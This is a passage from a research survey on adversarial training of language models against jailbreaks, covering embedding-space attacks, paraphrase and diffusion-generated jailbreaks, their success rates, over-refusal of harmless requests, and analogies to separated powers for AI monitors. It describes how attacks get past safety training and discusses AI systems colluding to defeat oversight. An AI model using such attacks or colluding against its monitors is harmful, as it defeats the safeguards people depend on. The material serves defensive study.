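Latent adversarial training applies the same search to the model's hidden layers. As in relaxed adversarial training, the opponent does not have to construct an input that would produce the harmful internal state. Xhonneux and colleagues note that an early version by Casper and co-authors sometimes made models more likely to forget triggers planted in their training data.

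### Close embeddings and close meanings

A perturbed embedding usually matches no token. For example, two token vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, which is 28 times the distance an opponent with a limit of 0.05 can move either of them. If all tokens are spaced like this, the original prompt is the only real text in the uncertainty set.

A reworded prompt can keep its meaning but lie far from the original in embedding space. A translation changes nearly every token and usually the number of tokens. The embedding set contains only sequences of the original length, so it excludes translations of a different length whatever the value of ε. Small changes in wording can also alter the meaning completely. For example, changing one or two words can turn a question about killing a Linux process into one about murder. Even a perfect search over embeddings would therefore guarantee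 almost nothing about real prompts outside the training data.

Any protection against text attacks has to come from generalisation, which only experiments can establish. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and reported much better resistance to three kinds of text attack not used in training. They also found that earlier evaluations had used the chat format for harmful requests but not for tests of ability. This had hidden how often the model trained with the earlier, more compute-intensive method refused harmless requests.

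Later tests were less favourable. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (*MixAT*, 2025) attacked the released version of Zephyr-7B that Xhonneux and colleagues had trained against attacks on its embeddings. Adding an optimised string succeeded on 5% of harmful requests, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 40%. At least one of the full set of attacks worked on 70% of the requests.

### A theory of continuous training

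Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for the partial transfer to text. They study a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with a single linear attention layer. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved question. During training, the opponent shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, it shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, in imitation of an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt. They prove that

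$$\text{worst-case risk}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, and Fu and Wang conclude that this is why training on shifted embeddings protects against attacks on the input.

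The size of the effect depends on the singular values. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising ε from 0 to 0.05, the radius used in the experiments, reduces the fraction by less than 0.001%. If the smallest is 0.05, the same change halves the fraction. Training also determines the singular values, so they may change with ε and offset this reduction. The O(1) term does not shrink as ε increases.

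The theorem describes the best solution of a surrogate objective, which is an upper bound on the real adversarial loss, when training begins from a particular kind of starting point. More importantly, the model it covers takes vectors of real numbers as inputs and embeds them with a linear map, so a small change to an input always produces a proportionally small change to its embedding. The model has no equivalent of a rewording that changes every token but keeps the meaning, which is the hard case for text.

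Fu and Wang also derive a recommendation to add a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. They tested it on six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, ordinary continuous training cut the success rate of one string-search attack from 75% to 7%, and that of rewordings by another model from 56% to 12%. It also made the model's answers much worse. A judge preferred them to an older reference model's answers 91% of the time before training and 16% afterwards. With the penalty, the judge preferred them 29% of the time, and robustness was similar. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the penalty lowered the preference rate from 46% to 30%.

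These results only weakly support the theory. The runs with the penalty also used a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 for the attack loss, which could explain their better answers on some models. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on robustness or usefulness in tests on two models. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser hides the effect by automatically rescaling gradients.

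### Rewordings and embeddings together

Dékány and colleagues enlarge the uncertainty set so that it contains more of the text that attackers use. Their opponent first replaces the request with a persuasive paraphrase and then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings:

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\},$$

where 𝓡(x) is the set of paraphrases. Each training batch has an equal chance of using paraphrases or the original requests, and the opponent shifts the embeddings in both cases.

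For each model, the table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the percentage of 250 harmless requests, many of which sound harmful, that the model answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 / 99 | 90 / 98 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| Shifted embeddings only | 68 / 50 | 83 / 48 | 93 / 52 | 83 / 42 |
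| Paraphrases only | 78 / 94 | 70 / 84 | 85 / 72 | 100 / 92 |
| MixAT | 15 / 74 | 25 / 40 | 15 / 40 | 8 / 47 |

MixAT, which trains on paraphrased requests with shifted embeddings, did far better than training on either change alone, including against attacks absent from its training. On Zephyr-7B, human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 5% of requests after MixAT and on 58% after training on paraphrases alone. Training on paraphrases and shifted embeddings in separate batches was less effective than MixAT, with at least one attack succeeding on 23% of requests for Zephyr-7B and 38% for Llama3-8B. Shifting the embeddings of a paraphrase produces inputs that neither change produces alone.

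*MixAT* also tests the inner maximisation directly by training one version on attacks prepared in advance against the original model, instead of searching again as the model changed. At least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests for Zephyr-7B, compared with 12.5% when the search was repeated during training, and on 52.5% for Llama3-8B, compared with 25%. (The paper gives both 12.5% and 15% for Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request.) Training on a fixed set of attacks is therefore not a substitute for searching for attacks against the current model.

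The loss of usefulness is easy to miss in standard tests. Llama3-8B scored 60.8% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge before MixAT and 59.1% after it, but its score for multi-turn conversation fell from 73 to 56 out of 100. It also refused 60% of the harmless requests it was given, up from 2%.

The success rates are imprecise because they are based on only 40 harmful requests. Six successes out of 40 is 15%, but the true rate could be from about 6% to 30%. For Llama3-8B, adding string-search attacks to a tenth of the training examples cut the success rate from 25% to 15%, but training took almost eight times as long.

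### Training on a wider distribution of prompts

That stronger version of MixAT fared much worse in tests by Hu and colleagues. At least one attack succeeded on 77% of requests for Llama3-8B and 75% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 15% and 5% in the original evaluation. The two evaluations used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, but most of the gap comes from one new attack, which uses prompts generated by a diffusion language model. No other attack in Hu and colleagues' tests succeeded on more than 5% of requests.

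Adversarially trained models can refuse an elaborate optimised attack and still answer the same request when it is put in another tense or language. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to a general problem in training. The training set contains too few kinds of prompt, and the opponent searches only near those. The rewordings are ordinary text, so a better search around each training prompt would not reliably find them. Robust overfitting in image classifiers is similar because the search never reaches the neighbourhood of a test image.

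Hu and colleagues' remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model to generate more prompts. Ordinary language models write from left to right and estimate the probability of an answer given a prompt. Diffusion models can fill in missing text at any position, so they can also generate likely prompts for a given answer. For each type of harmful request, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were about to train. During training, the opponent then shifted the embeddings of these prompts. The number of search steps was limited, but the distance the embeddings could move was not.

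Their theorem compares the worst-case loss averaged over real prompts, R_pop, with the same loss averaged over generated ones, R_diff. It assumes that the loss never exceeds M in absolute value and that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for an answer is at most ε. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Then

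$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}\rvert\;\le\;2M\varepsilon.$$

If 5% of real harmful prompts are in a language that the generator never uses, ε is at least 0.05. With M = 10, the bound on the difference between the two losses is then at least 1. The model could fail on every prompt in that language, because the theorem limits only the average loss.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that ε is small, which Hu and colleagues call conditional fidelity. Nobody can measure ε without knowing the true distribution of harmful prompts. Selecting the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also changes the distribution, so the model trains on a different one from the one in the theorem. The result justifies looking for a better generator, but gives no numerical guarantee for the trained model.

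The experiments used 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark than the training requests. The table gives results for Llama3-8B as percentages. "Random variations" means many random changes to the text of a prompt, and "generated prompts" come from the diffusion model.

| Training | String search | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
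| No adversarial training | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Shifted embeddings only | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| MixAT with string search | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

The training methods in the second and fourth rows stopped different attacks. Training on shifted embeddings stopped the random variations but not the generated prompts, and training on generated prompts did the reverse. Covering more kinds of prompt and searching around each one both helped, but neither could replace the other.

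Distributional Adversarial Training's advantage over MixAT comes entirely from the generated prompts, which are the same kind it uses itself. The two methods performed about equally well on the other attacks. The main comparison does not include changes of tense or translations, the failures that motivated the method. The comparison therefore shows that models can learn to resist a strong and varied kind of attack, but is weak evidence that they will resist a new kind.

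When Hu and colleagues trained the model on one effective generated prompt for each harmful request, this attack succeeded on 54% of requests. Training on the 16 most effective prompts per request reduced that to 22%, but with the 16 least effective, the attack succeeded on 61%. Adding varied text is therefore not enough, since the prompts also have to make the current model fail.

### Harms never named in training

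All of these methods train on harmful requests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tested whether a model can learn to refuse them without training on any. They trained a model to agree with 45 statements about desirable traits, such as choosing words with care, and to disagree with 21 statements about undesirable ones. The opponent shifted the model's internal activations to make it give the wrong response. Earlier latent adversarial training used about 150,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 harmful ones.

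On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of string search from 27% to 0%, and that of one kind of rewording by another model from 26% to 6%. On Llama 2, it cut the success rate of string search only from 40% to 34%. A version tuned for robustness lowered that rate to 16% but answered fewer ordinary requests.

Le and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on six collections of harmful requests. After training, the model failed to refuse 2.6% of them on average, down from 6.9%. This suggests some transfer to harms that the training never named, but because the only comparison is with the original model, it cannot show that training on traits transfers better than training on explicit harms.

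The content of the statements mattered. When Le and colleagues reversed the target responses, training raised the rewording attack's success rate from 26% to 38%. The undesirable traits included malice, however, which makes the transfer less surprising.

General caution may explain part of the result. On a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, the trained model refused 97.3%, and a model from earlier latent adversarial training refused 99.6%. A model that refuses nearly everything that looks dangerous will also refuse many unfamiliar harmful requests, even if it hasn't learned to tell them from harmless ones. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, with accuracy on school mathematics problems dropping from 75.4% to 73.7%.

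### Attacker and defender trained together

Developers who use an attacker model usually train it first, then train the defender on its prompts, and repeat. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues train the two together in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026). The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A judge model checks that the rewrite keeps the original intent, then chooses the better answer from each pair. The defender should comply with harmless requests and respond to harmful ones with safe, related information.

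In earlier self-play work, Liu and co-authors (2025) used one network as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Paulus and colleagues object that a network that can write attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender, and that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to answer harmful requests and deflect harmless ones.

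A penalty of strength β keeps each model close to the reference model from which it started. If R_def and R_att are the two players' rewards, s is the original request and x the rewritten prompt, the best strategies are

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R_{\text{def}}/\beta},\qquad \rho^*(x|s)\propto\rho_{\text{ref}}(x|s)\,e^{\bar R_{\text{att}}/\beta},$$

where π is the defender, ρ the attacker, and the bar denotes an average over the defender's answers. Paulus and colleagues observe that this pair is the unique Nash equilibrium.

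The claim assumes that each player can adjust its probabilities for every prompt separately, which real networks cannot do because all prompts share the same parameters. The derivation also lets the defender's best answer depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, while the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer both. The rewards come from a judge's choices, so the judge's accuracy limits how safe the equilibrium is.

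A saddle point bounds the defender's loss against every permitted opponent, but an equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game is not guaranteed to. Here the ideal defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, regardless of the attacker. Actual training still needs an attacker because it can cover only a small sample of prompts.

Even the ideal attacker would leave some successful prompts out of that sample. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. If a successful attack earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the attacker is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reference model to produce a given successful prompt. If the reference model produces such a prompt with probability 10⁻¹², the attacker produces it with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. Training used at most 64,000 attacks (1,000 steps, 32 requests per step and two attacks per request), so the chance that this prompt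 ever appeared is at most about 0.1%.

Gradient training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists, as the theorems on two learners showed. A direct test would freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. The main results are instead success rates on collections of existing jailbreaks. The table shows them for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Human-written jailbreaks |
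|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-play with one network | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| Joint training | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Joint training, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Joint training, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Joint training, no averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Joint training clearly made this model safer, but most of the gain remained when the attacker did not learn to attack better. The attacker's improvement mattered less than two other choices, comparing answers in pairs and generating the training examples with a running average of recent parameters, which makes training more stable. The WildJailbreak result also doesn't measure safety on unfamiliar data, because the training requests came from the same collection.

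Training protected unevenly against attacks that adapted to the trained model. One attack, in which another model reworded the requests, succeeded on 7.2% of them, down from 45.0%. String search still succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than against the self-play model. String search can produce unreadable strings, whereas Paulus and colleagues deliberately restricted their attacker to readable text. On Llama3.1-8B, human-written jailbreaks still succeeded on 42.0% of requests, down from 49.3%. The share of harmless requests that the model answered on one test fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

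### Deployed systems

The models in these experiments have 2 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are much less capable than the systems companies offer in 2026. Evidence from deployed systems would be more relevant to users, but it is hard to tell from such evidence what adversarial training contributes.

Attacks on commercial models have often succeeded. Xhonneux and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which adaptive attacks reached nearly 100% success on widely used models, and Dékány and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks could still consistently force harmful answers from frontier models. The developers' safety training as a whole was therefore insufficient, but we cannot infer from these results how the same models would have performed with more or less adversarial training.

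When a developer's system card (a report published with a model) or a public institute gives an attack success rate for a deployed product, that rate usually reflects several defences together, so readers cannot tell from it alone how robust the model is. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of passing a filter on prompts, then a 25% chance of getting a harmful answer from the model, then a 20% chance of getting that answer past a second filter. The attack succeeds 1% of the time. A model that always gives the harmful answer would have the same success rate behind filters that each let through 10%.

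Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt at different temperatures. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, hardly changed the average success rate but increased the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful. If attempts are independent, a 2% success rate per attempt becomes 18% per request with ten attempts and 87% with a hundred.

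Comparing a new model with its predecessor does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because developers usually change the training data, the model's size, the refusal training and the filters at the same time. Attackers change their methods too. A lower attack success rate may mean that the model is more robust or that the testers used attacks the developer already knew. The reversal in MixAT's results, from 15% to 77% under a different set of attacks, shows how much the choice of attacks could matter. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one against an adapting opponent and one without, place them behind identical filters, and let testers adapt their attacks to each.

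## Analogies to balanced opposing forces

Some arguments for adversarial training rest on analogy rather than on theorems or experiments. The reasoning is that because opposing forces keep some things outside machine learning steady, an opponent could also steady a model, even on inputs that were not in its training data.

### What each analogy would show

*Alignment via opposed values* gives several examples of balanced opposing forces. Fingers grip an object by pressing towards each other. Antagonistic muscles pull a joint in opposite directions, so one can slow and smooth a movement that the other starts. Courts set a prosecutor against a defence lawyer, and markets set buyers who want low prices against sellers who want high ones. The essay is about agents that act on each other, not about training a model, so readers have to make the connection to machine learning themselves.

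*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, whose competition improves both until nobody can tell the fakes from real money. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the separation of powers in the proposed American constitution. He wanted rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives".

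Applied to a trained model, each example supports a different claim.

| Example | Claim about a model trained against an opponent |
|---|---|
| Gripping fingers | Pressure from both sides, such as penalties for refusing too much and too little, holds its behaviour in place |
| Antagonistic muscles | The opponent stops corrections from overshooting |
| Prosecution and defence | The opponent exposes faults that nobody else would have looked for |
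| Buyers and sellers | The contest finds the right behaviour without anyone specifying it |
| Counterfeiters and police | Each side's progress forces the other to improve |
| Separated powers | The system is safe even if the model's goals are bad |

### Four questions

The truth of such a claim about a deployed model depends on whether a disturbance produces a restoring force, whether the balance point is the behaviour people want, whether the opponent remains after training, and whether the opponent acts on the situations that arise in deployment.

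| System | Restoring force? | Wanted balance point? | Opponent remains? | Acts on situations in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping fingers | Yes, up to the strength of the grip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antagonistic muscles | Yes, under the nervous system's control | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Prosecution and defence | Partly, as each side answers the other | Only if the sides are well matched and the judge is fair | Until the verdict or appeal | Yes |
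| Buyers and sellers | Usually, since high prices leave goods unsold | Not if the price ignores costs such as pollution | Yes | Yes |
| Separated powers | Yes, if each branch can resist the others | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| Generator and discriminator | Sometimes, during training | Only under the conditions of the theorem | No | No |
| Classifier after adversarial training | Not after release | Only if the loss measures the right thing | No | No |

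In the first five rows, the opposing forces are still present when people rely on the result, but in the last two they are usually gone by then.

### Springs and frozen weights

Suppose an object sits between two springs of stiffness k₁ and k₂. If it moves a distance u from its resting point, the springs exert a total force of

$$F=-(k_1+k_2)\,u.$$

With two springs of 50 newtons per metre, a displacement of 10 centimetres produces a force of 10 newtons towards the centre. Friction gradually removes the energy, and the object comes to rest at the centre. Without friction it would swing back and forth forever, as the players in the game xy circle their equilibrium.

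The springs restore the object's position because their net force changes as the object moves and always opposes the displacement. Balance alone does not produce this restoring force. If two tug-of-war teams each pull with a steady 1,000 newtons and someone shifts the rope by 10 centimetres, the pulls are still equal and nothing moves the rope back. An iron ball on a track midway between two equal magnets is also balanced, but a small push sends it towards the nearer magnet.

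Training updates can act like springs that pull the model and its opponent back to equilibrium. Let the loss be f = x²/2 + xy − y²/2, where the model controls x and the opponent controls y. The equilibrium is (0, 0). If something moves x to 0.5 during training, simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 bring the pair back to within 0.004 of the equilibrium after 50 updates. After training, the developer removes the opponent and freezes the weights. If compressing the model for use on a phone then changes x to 0.5, there are no more updates to correct it, so x stays at 0.5 and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.25.

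Unfamiliar inputs do not change the weights, but nothing corrects the resulting errors. The wildlife classifier applies the same function to every photograph from a new site, so mistaking one badger for a deer does not make it less likely to misidentify the next one.

A fixed rule can still correct disturbances if it acts repeatedly and responds to the results. A thermostat doesn't learn, but it brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. A frozen agent can do this too. If someone moves the corner-running mouse from the maze experiments to another spot, it will probably return to the corner, because its behaviour is stable around the wrong goal.

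### A generator without its discriminator

The history *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that the discriminator is used only during training, after which the generator makes images alone. Removing the discriminator does little harm, because the generator receives the same kind of random noise in use as in training. For the same reason, a good generator is weak evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

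Online debates about AI alignment also consider what happens if the discriminator stops training but the generator continues. One participant predicted that a generator of faces would then start to produce strange, inhuman images. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to expect something like this. Against a fixed discriminator, the best generator produces only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

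Suppose a frozen discriminator assigns realistic photographs of deer and foxes a probability D of 0.5 of being real, but assigns an odd pattern of stripes 0.9. The generator minimises the average of log(1 − D), which is −0.69 for the photographs and −2.30 for the stripes, so further training favours stripes. The loss of image quality in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments with a frozen discriminator fits this prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues already warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

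The debate concerns GANs partly because many agents learn in a similar way, from a second network, called a critic, that predicts how good an action is. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and an agent that keeps training can drift towards actions that the critic overrates. The usual solution is to keep retraining the critic. This example supports continuing to train one side while the other is still optimising, but it does not imply that a model gets worse when it and its opponent are both frozen.

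### Even contests between weak players

An even score says little about how good either player is. The standard chess rating formula predicts player A's average score against player B from the difference between their ratings alone:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Two beginners rated 800 each expect half the points, and so do two grandmasters rated 2,600.

A discriminator that does no better than guessing is similarly ambiguous because, as Arora and colleagues proved, it may be too small to detect a lack of variety in the generator's output. In experiments by Metz and colleagues, the discriminator's size greatly affected that variety. Their data contained 1,000 kinds of image, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. With ordinary training, the generator covered an average of 628 kinds when the discriminator was half its size and 31 when the discriminator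 was a quarter of its size.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a game between learners has no single objective by which to measure progress. The score can stay level whether both sides improve, get worse or go round in circles. Biologists call constant adaptation just to keep up the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. According to *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), this pressure can preserve variety but can also trap both populations in cycles where improvements do not accumulate.

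Researchers therefore measure progress against opponents outside the current contest. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes tests against opponents from earlier and later generations. In a poker experiment covered by *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), Noble and Watson added fixed, hand-written strategies.

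*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared computer memory. The outside test was a set of 294 programs written by people. Programs evolved to beat a single opponent could together defeat or match 283 of these, but any one evolved program defeated only about 28%. When each new program had to beat all the previous winners, the programs became more general over many rounds.

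Training against a growing history of opponents therefore improved performance against programs not used in training. But the human-written programs were not built to beat these winners. KataGo, too, was far stronger than human players before researchers trained an opponent specifically to defeat it. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as convergence on a general strategy. If so, they might also share weaknesses.

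Even strong players can settle into a balance at the wrong point. *Alignment via opposed values* acknowledges that opposition helps only when the two sides are coordinated, as when two basketball teams agree on which spots on the floor are most valuable. Leagues also limit salaries and hold draft lotteries so that no team dominates. In adversarial training, the designer provides this coordination through the loss. If the loss is wrong, for example because it rewards reaching an empty corner, a stronger opponent only reinforces the mistake.

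### Madison's conditions

The separation of powers is the most demanding of the analogies, because Madison spelled out what it requires. Each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other branches and should not depend on those branches for their pay. Each branch also needs the means and the motive to resist the others, in proportion to the danger of attack. Madison thought the legislature was naturally the strongest branch, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers.

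Adversarial training usually falls short of these conditions. One developer builds both sides, often from the same model, so they may share blind spots, as KataGo's copies did. The developer also fixes the opponent's budget in advance, without knowing how large the shifts or attacks in deployment will be. Madison treated separated powers as a supplement to the primary control on government, its dependence on the people, and a game between two networks has no equivalent to that control.

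Multiple monitors catch more harmful actions when their errors are independent. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, together they miss only 0.1%, whereas three copies with the same blind spots still miss 10%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through APIs, and warns of correlated failures across many firms.

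Separate systems might also cooperate against the people who rely on them. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes the hope that AI systems could critique and supervise each other, making the arrangement safe even if no single system is. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* replies that systems capable enough to matter would probably collude. It compares them to factions of sociopaths in a city governed by children, where the children cannot keep the factions divided for long. The experiments on image classifiers and Go programs cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on what much more capable systems would do.

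### Damping, continued training and monitors

Supporters of the analogy can answer some of these objections by changing the method.

Damping can make two-player training settle down. In Metz and colleagues' method, the generator is trained against the discriminator's predicted next few updates, so it gains less from moving all its images to one place. On data in eight clusters, the generator moved from cluster to cluster under ordinary training but covered all eight when training looked ten updates ahead. With the quarter-size discriminator, looking ten updates ahead raised the number of digit combinations the generator produced from 31 to 327. The symplectic adjustment of Balduzzi and colleagues also reduces the cycling, but they acknowledge that it can raise a player's own loss. In both methods, the designer adds the damping, which works like friction and acts only during training.

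Training can also continue after release, so that the opponent stays and can use situations from deployment, but corrections then arrive late. A system that makes a million decisions a day and takes a week to retrain will make seven million decisions before the first correction. Retraining also requires a way to detect the error. A spring responds directly to displacement, but the wildlife classifier needs labelled photographs from the new site before anyone knows how to correct it. Any certificate computed for the old weights must also be recomputed.

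The most direct answer is a monitor that checks the model while it runs. Several recent designs borrow from separated powers:

- *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (2025) has a language model generate text, a second component set ethical constraints and a third interpret them in context.
- *AgentCity* (2026) lets agents write the rules for their work, has software carry the rules out and leaves adjudication to people. If the adjudicators fail to act on a warning, automatic freezes halt the suspect activity.
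- *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lets language-model agents propose actions, but a fixed set of signed policies decides which ones may go ahead.

This last design can give a guarantee on unfamiliar inputs. If a policy forbids changes to network routing during a software update, the check blocks every such change, whatever input led the agent to propose it. The guarantee covers only the actions that the policy names. The paper states that it also depends on the policy engine receiving accurate information and on the separate components being unable to combine to get around the engine. The check limits what the whole system does but does not correct the model's own errors.

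A monitor that has to learn what to block is less dependable, and the opponent from training may be a poor choice for the role. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* cites a test of the discriminators from BigGAN, a large image generator. They classified more than 98% of their training photographs as real, but only 50% to 55% of new photographs from the same collection. A discriminator like this would reject about half of the genuine images if it were used to check new ones.

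*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies Madison's ideas at a larger scale, to how power is divided among AI systems, people, states and companies. Dividing power this way could limit the damage from a model's mistakes, but it is not evidence about how often the model makes them.

### Suggesting methods and supporting guarantees

The analogies have been a good source of methods. The analogy of counterfeiters and police describes a training procedure that dominated image generation for several years. Madison's conditions suggest further improvements, such as building the opponent from a different model and keeping a check in place after release. Even a poor analogy can lead to a method that works, because researchers can test the method.

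An analogy is much weaker evidence for a guarantee, partly because people can usually find one to fit either result. *Against Synthesis* (2026), an essay that reads GAN training as a philosophical dialectic, compares single updates to Hegel's idea of contradictions that lead to a higher unity. Because training rarely settles at its equilibrium, the essay compares the whole process to Adorno's view that such tensions never fully resolve. An engineer could not have used these analogies to predict whether training would converge, since one fits convergence and the other fits its absence.

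A few inferences hold up under the four questions. An opponent can expose faults that average training misses, as the analogy of the prosecutor and defence lawyer suggests, and the maze experiments confirm this when the opponent can produce the relevant situations. Near a stable equilibrium, continued training can correct small disturbances to the weights. An independent check at run time can block the actions it recognises, including those that result from unfamiliar inputs.

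The analogy does not support conclusions about a frozen model. The model keeps what it learned from its opponent, and this may generalise, but nothing corrects it if it behaves badly on inputs that the opponent never produced. The density-ratio bound does not limit its failure rate on those inputs either.
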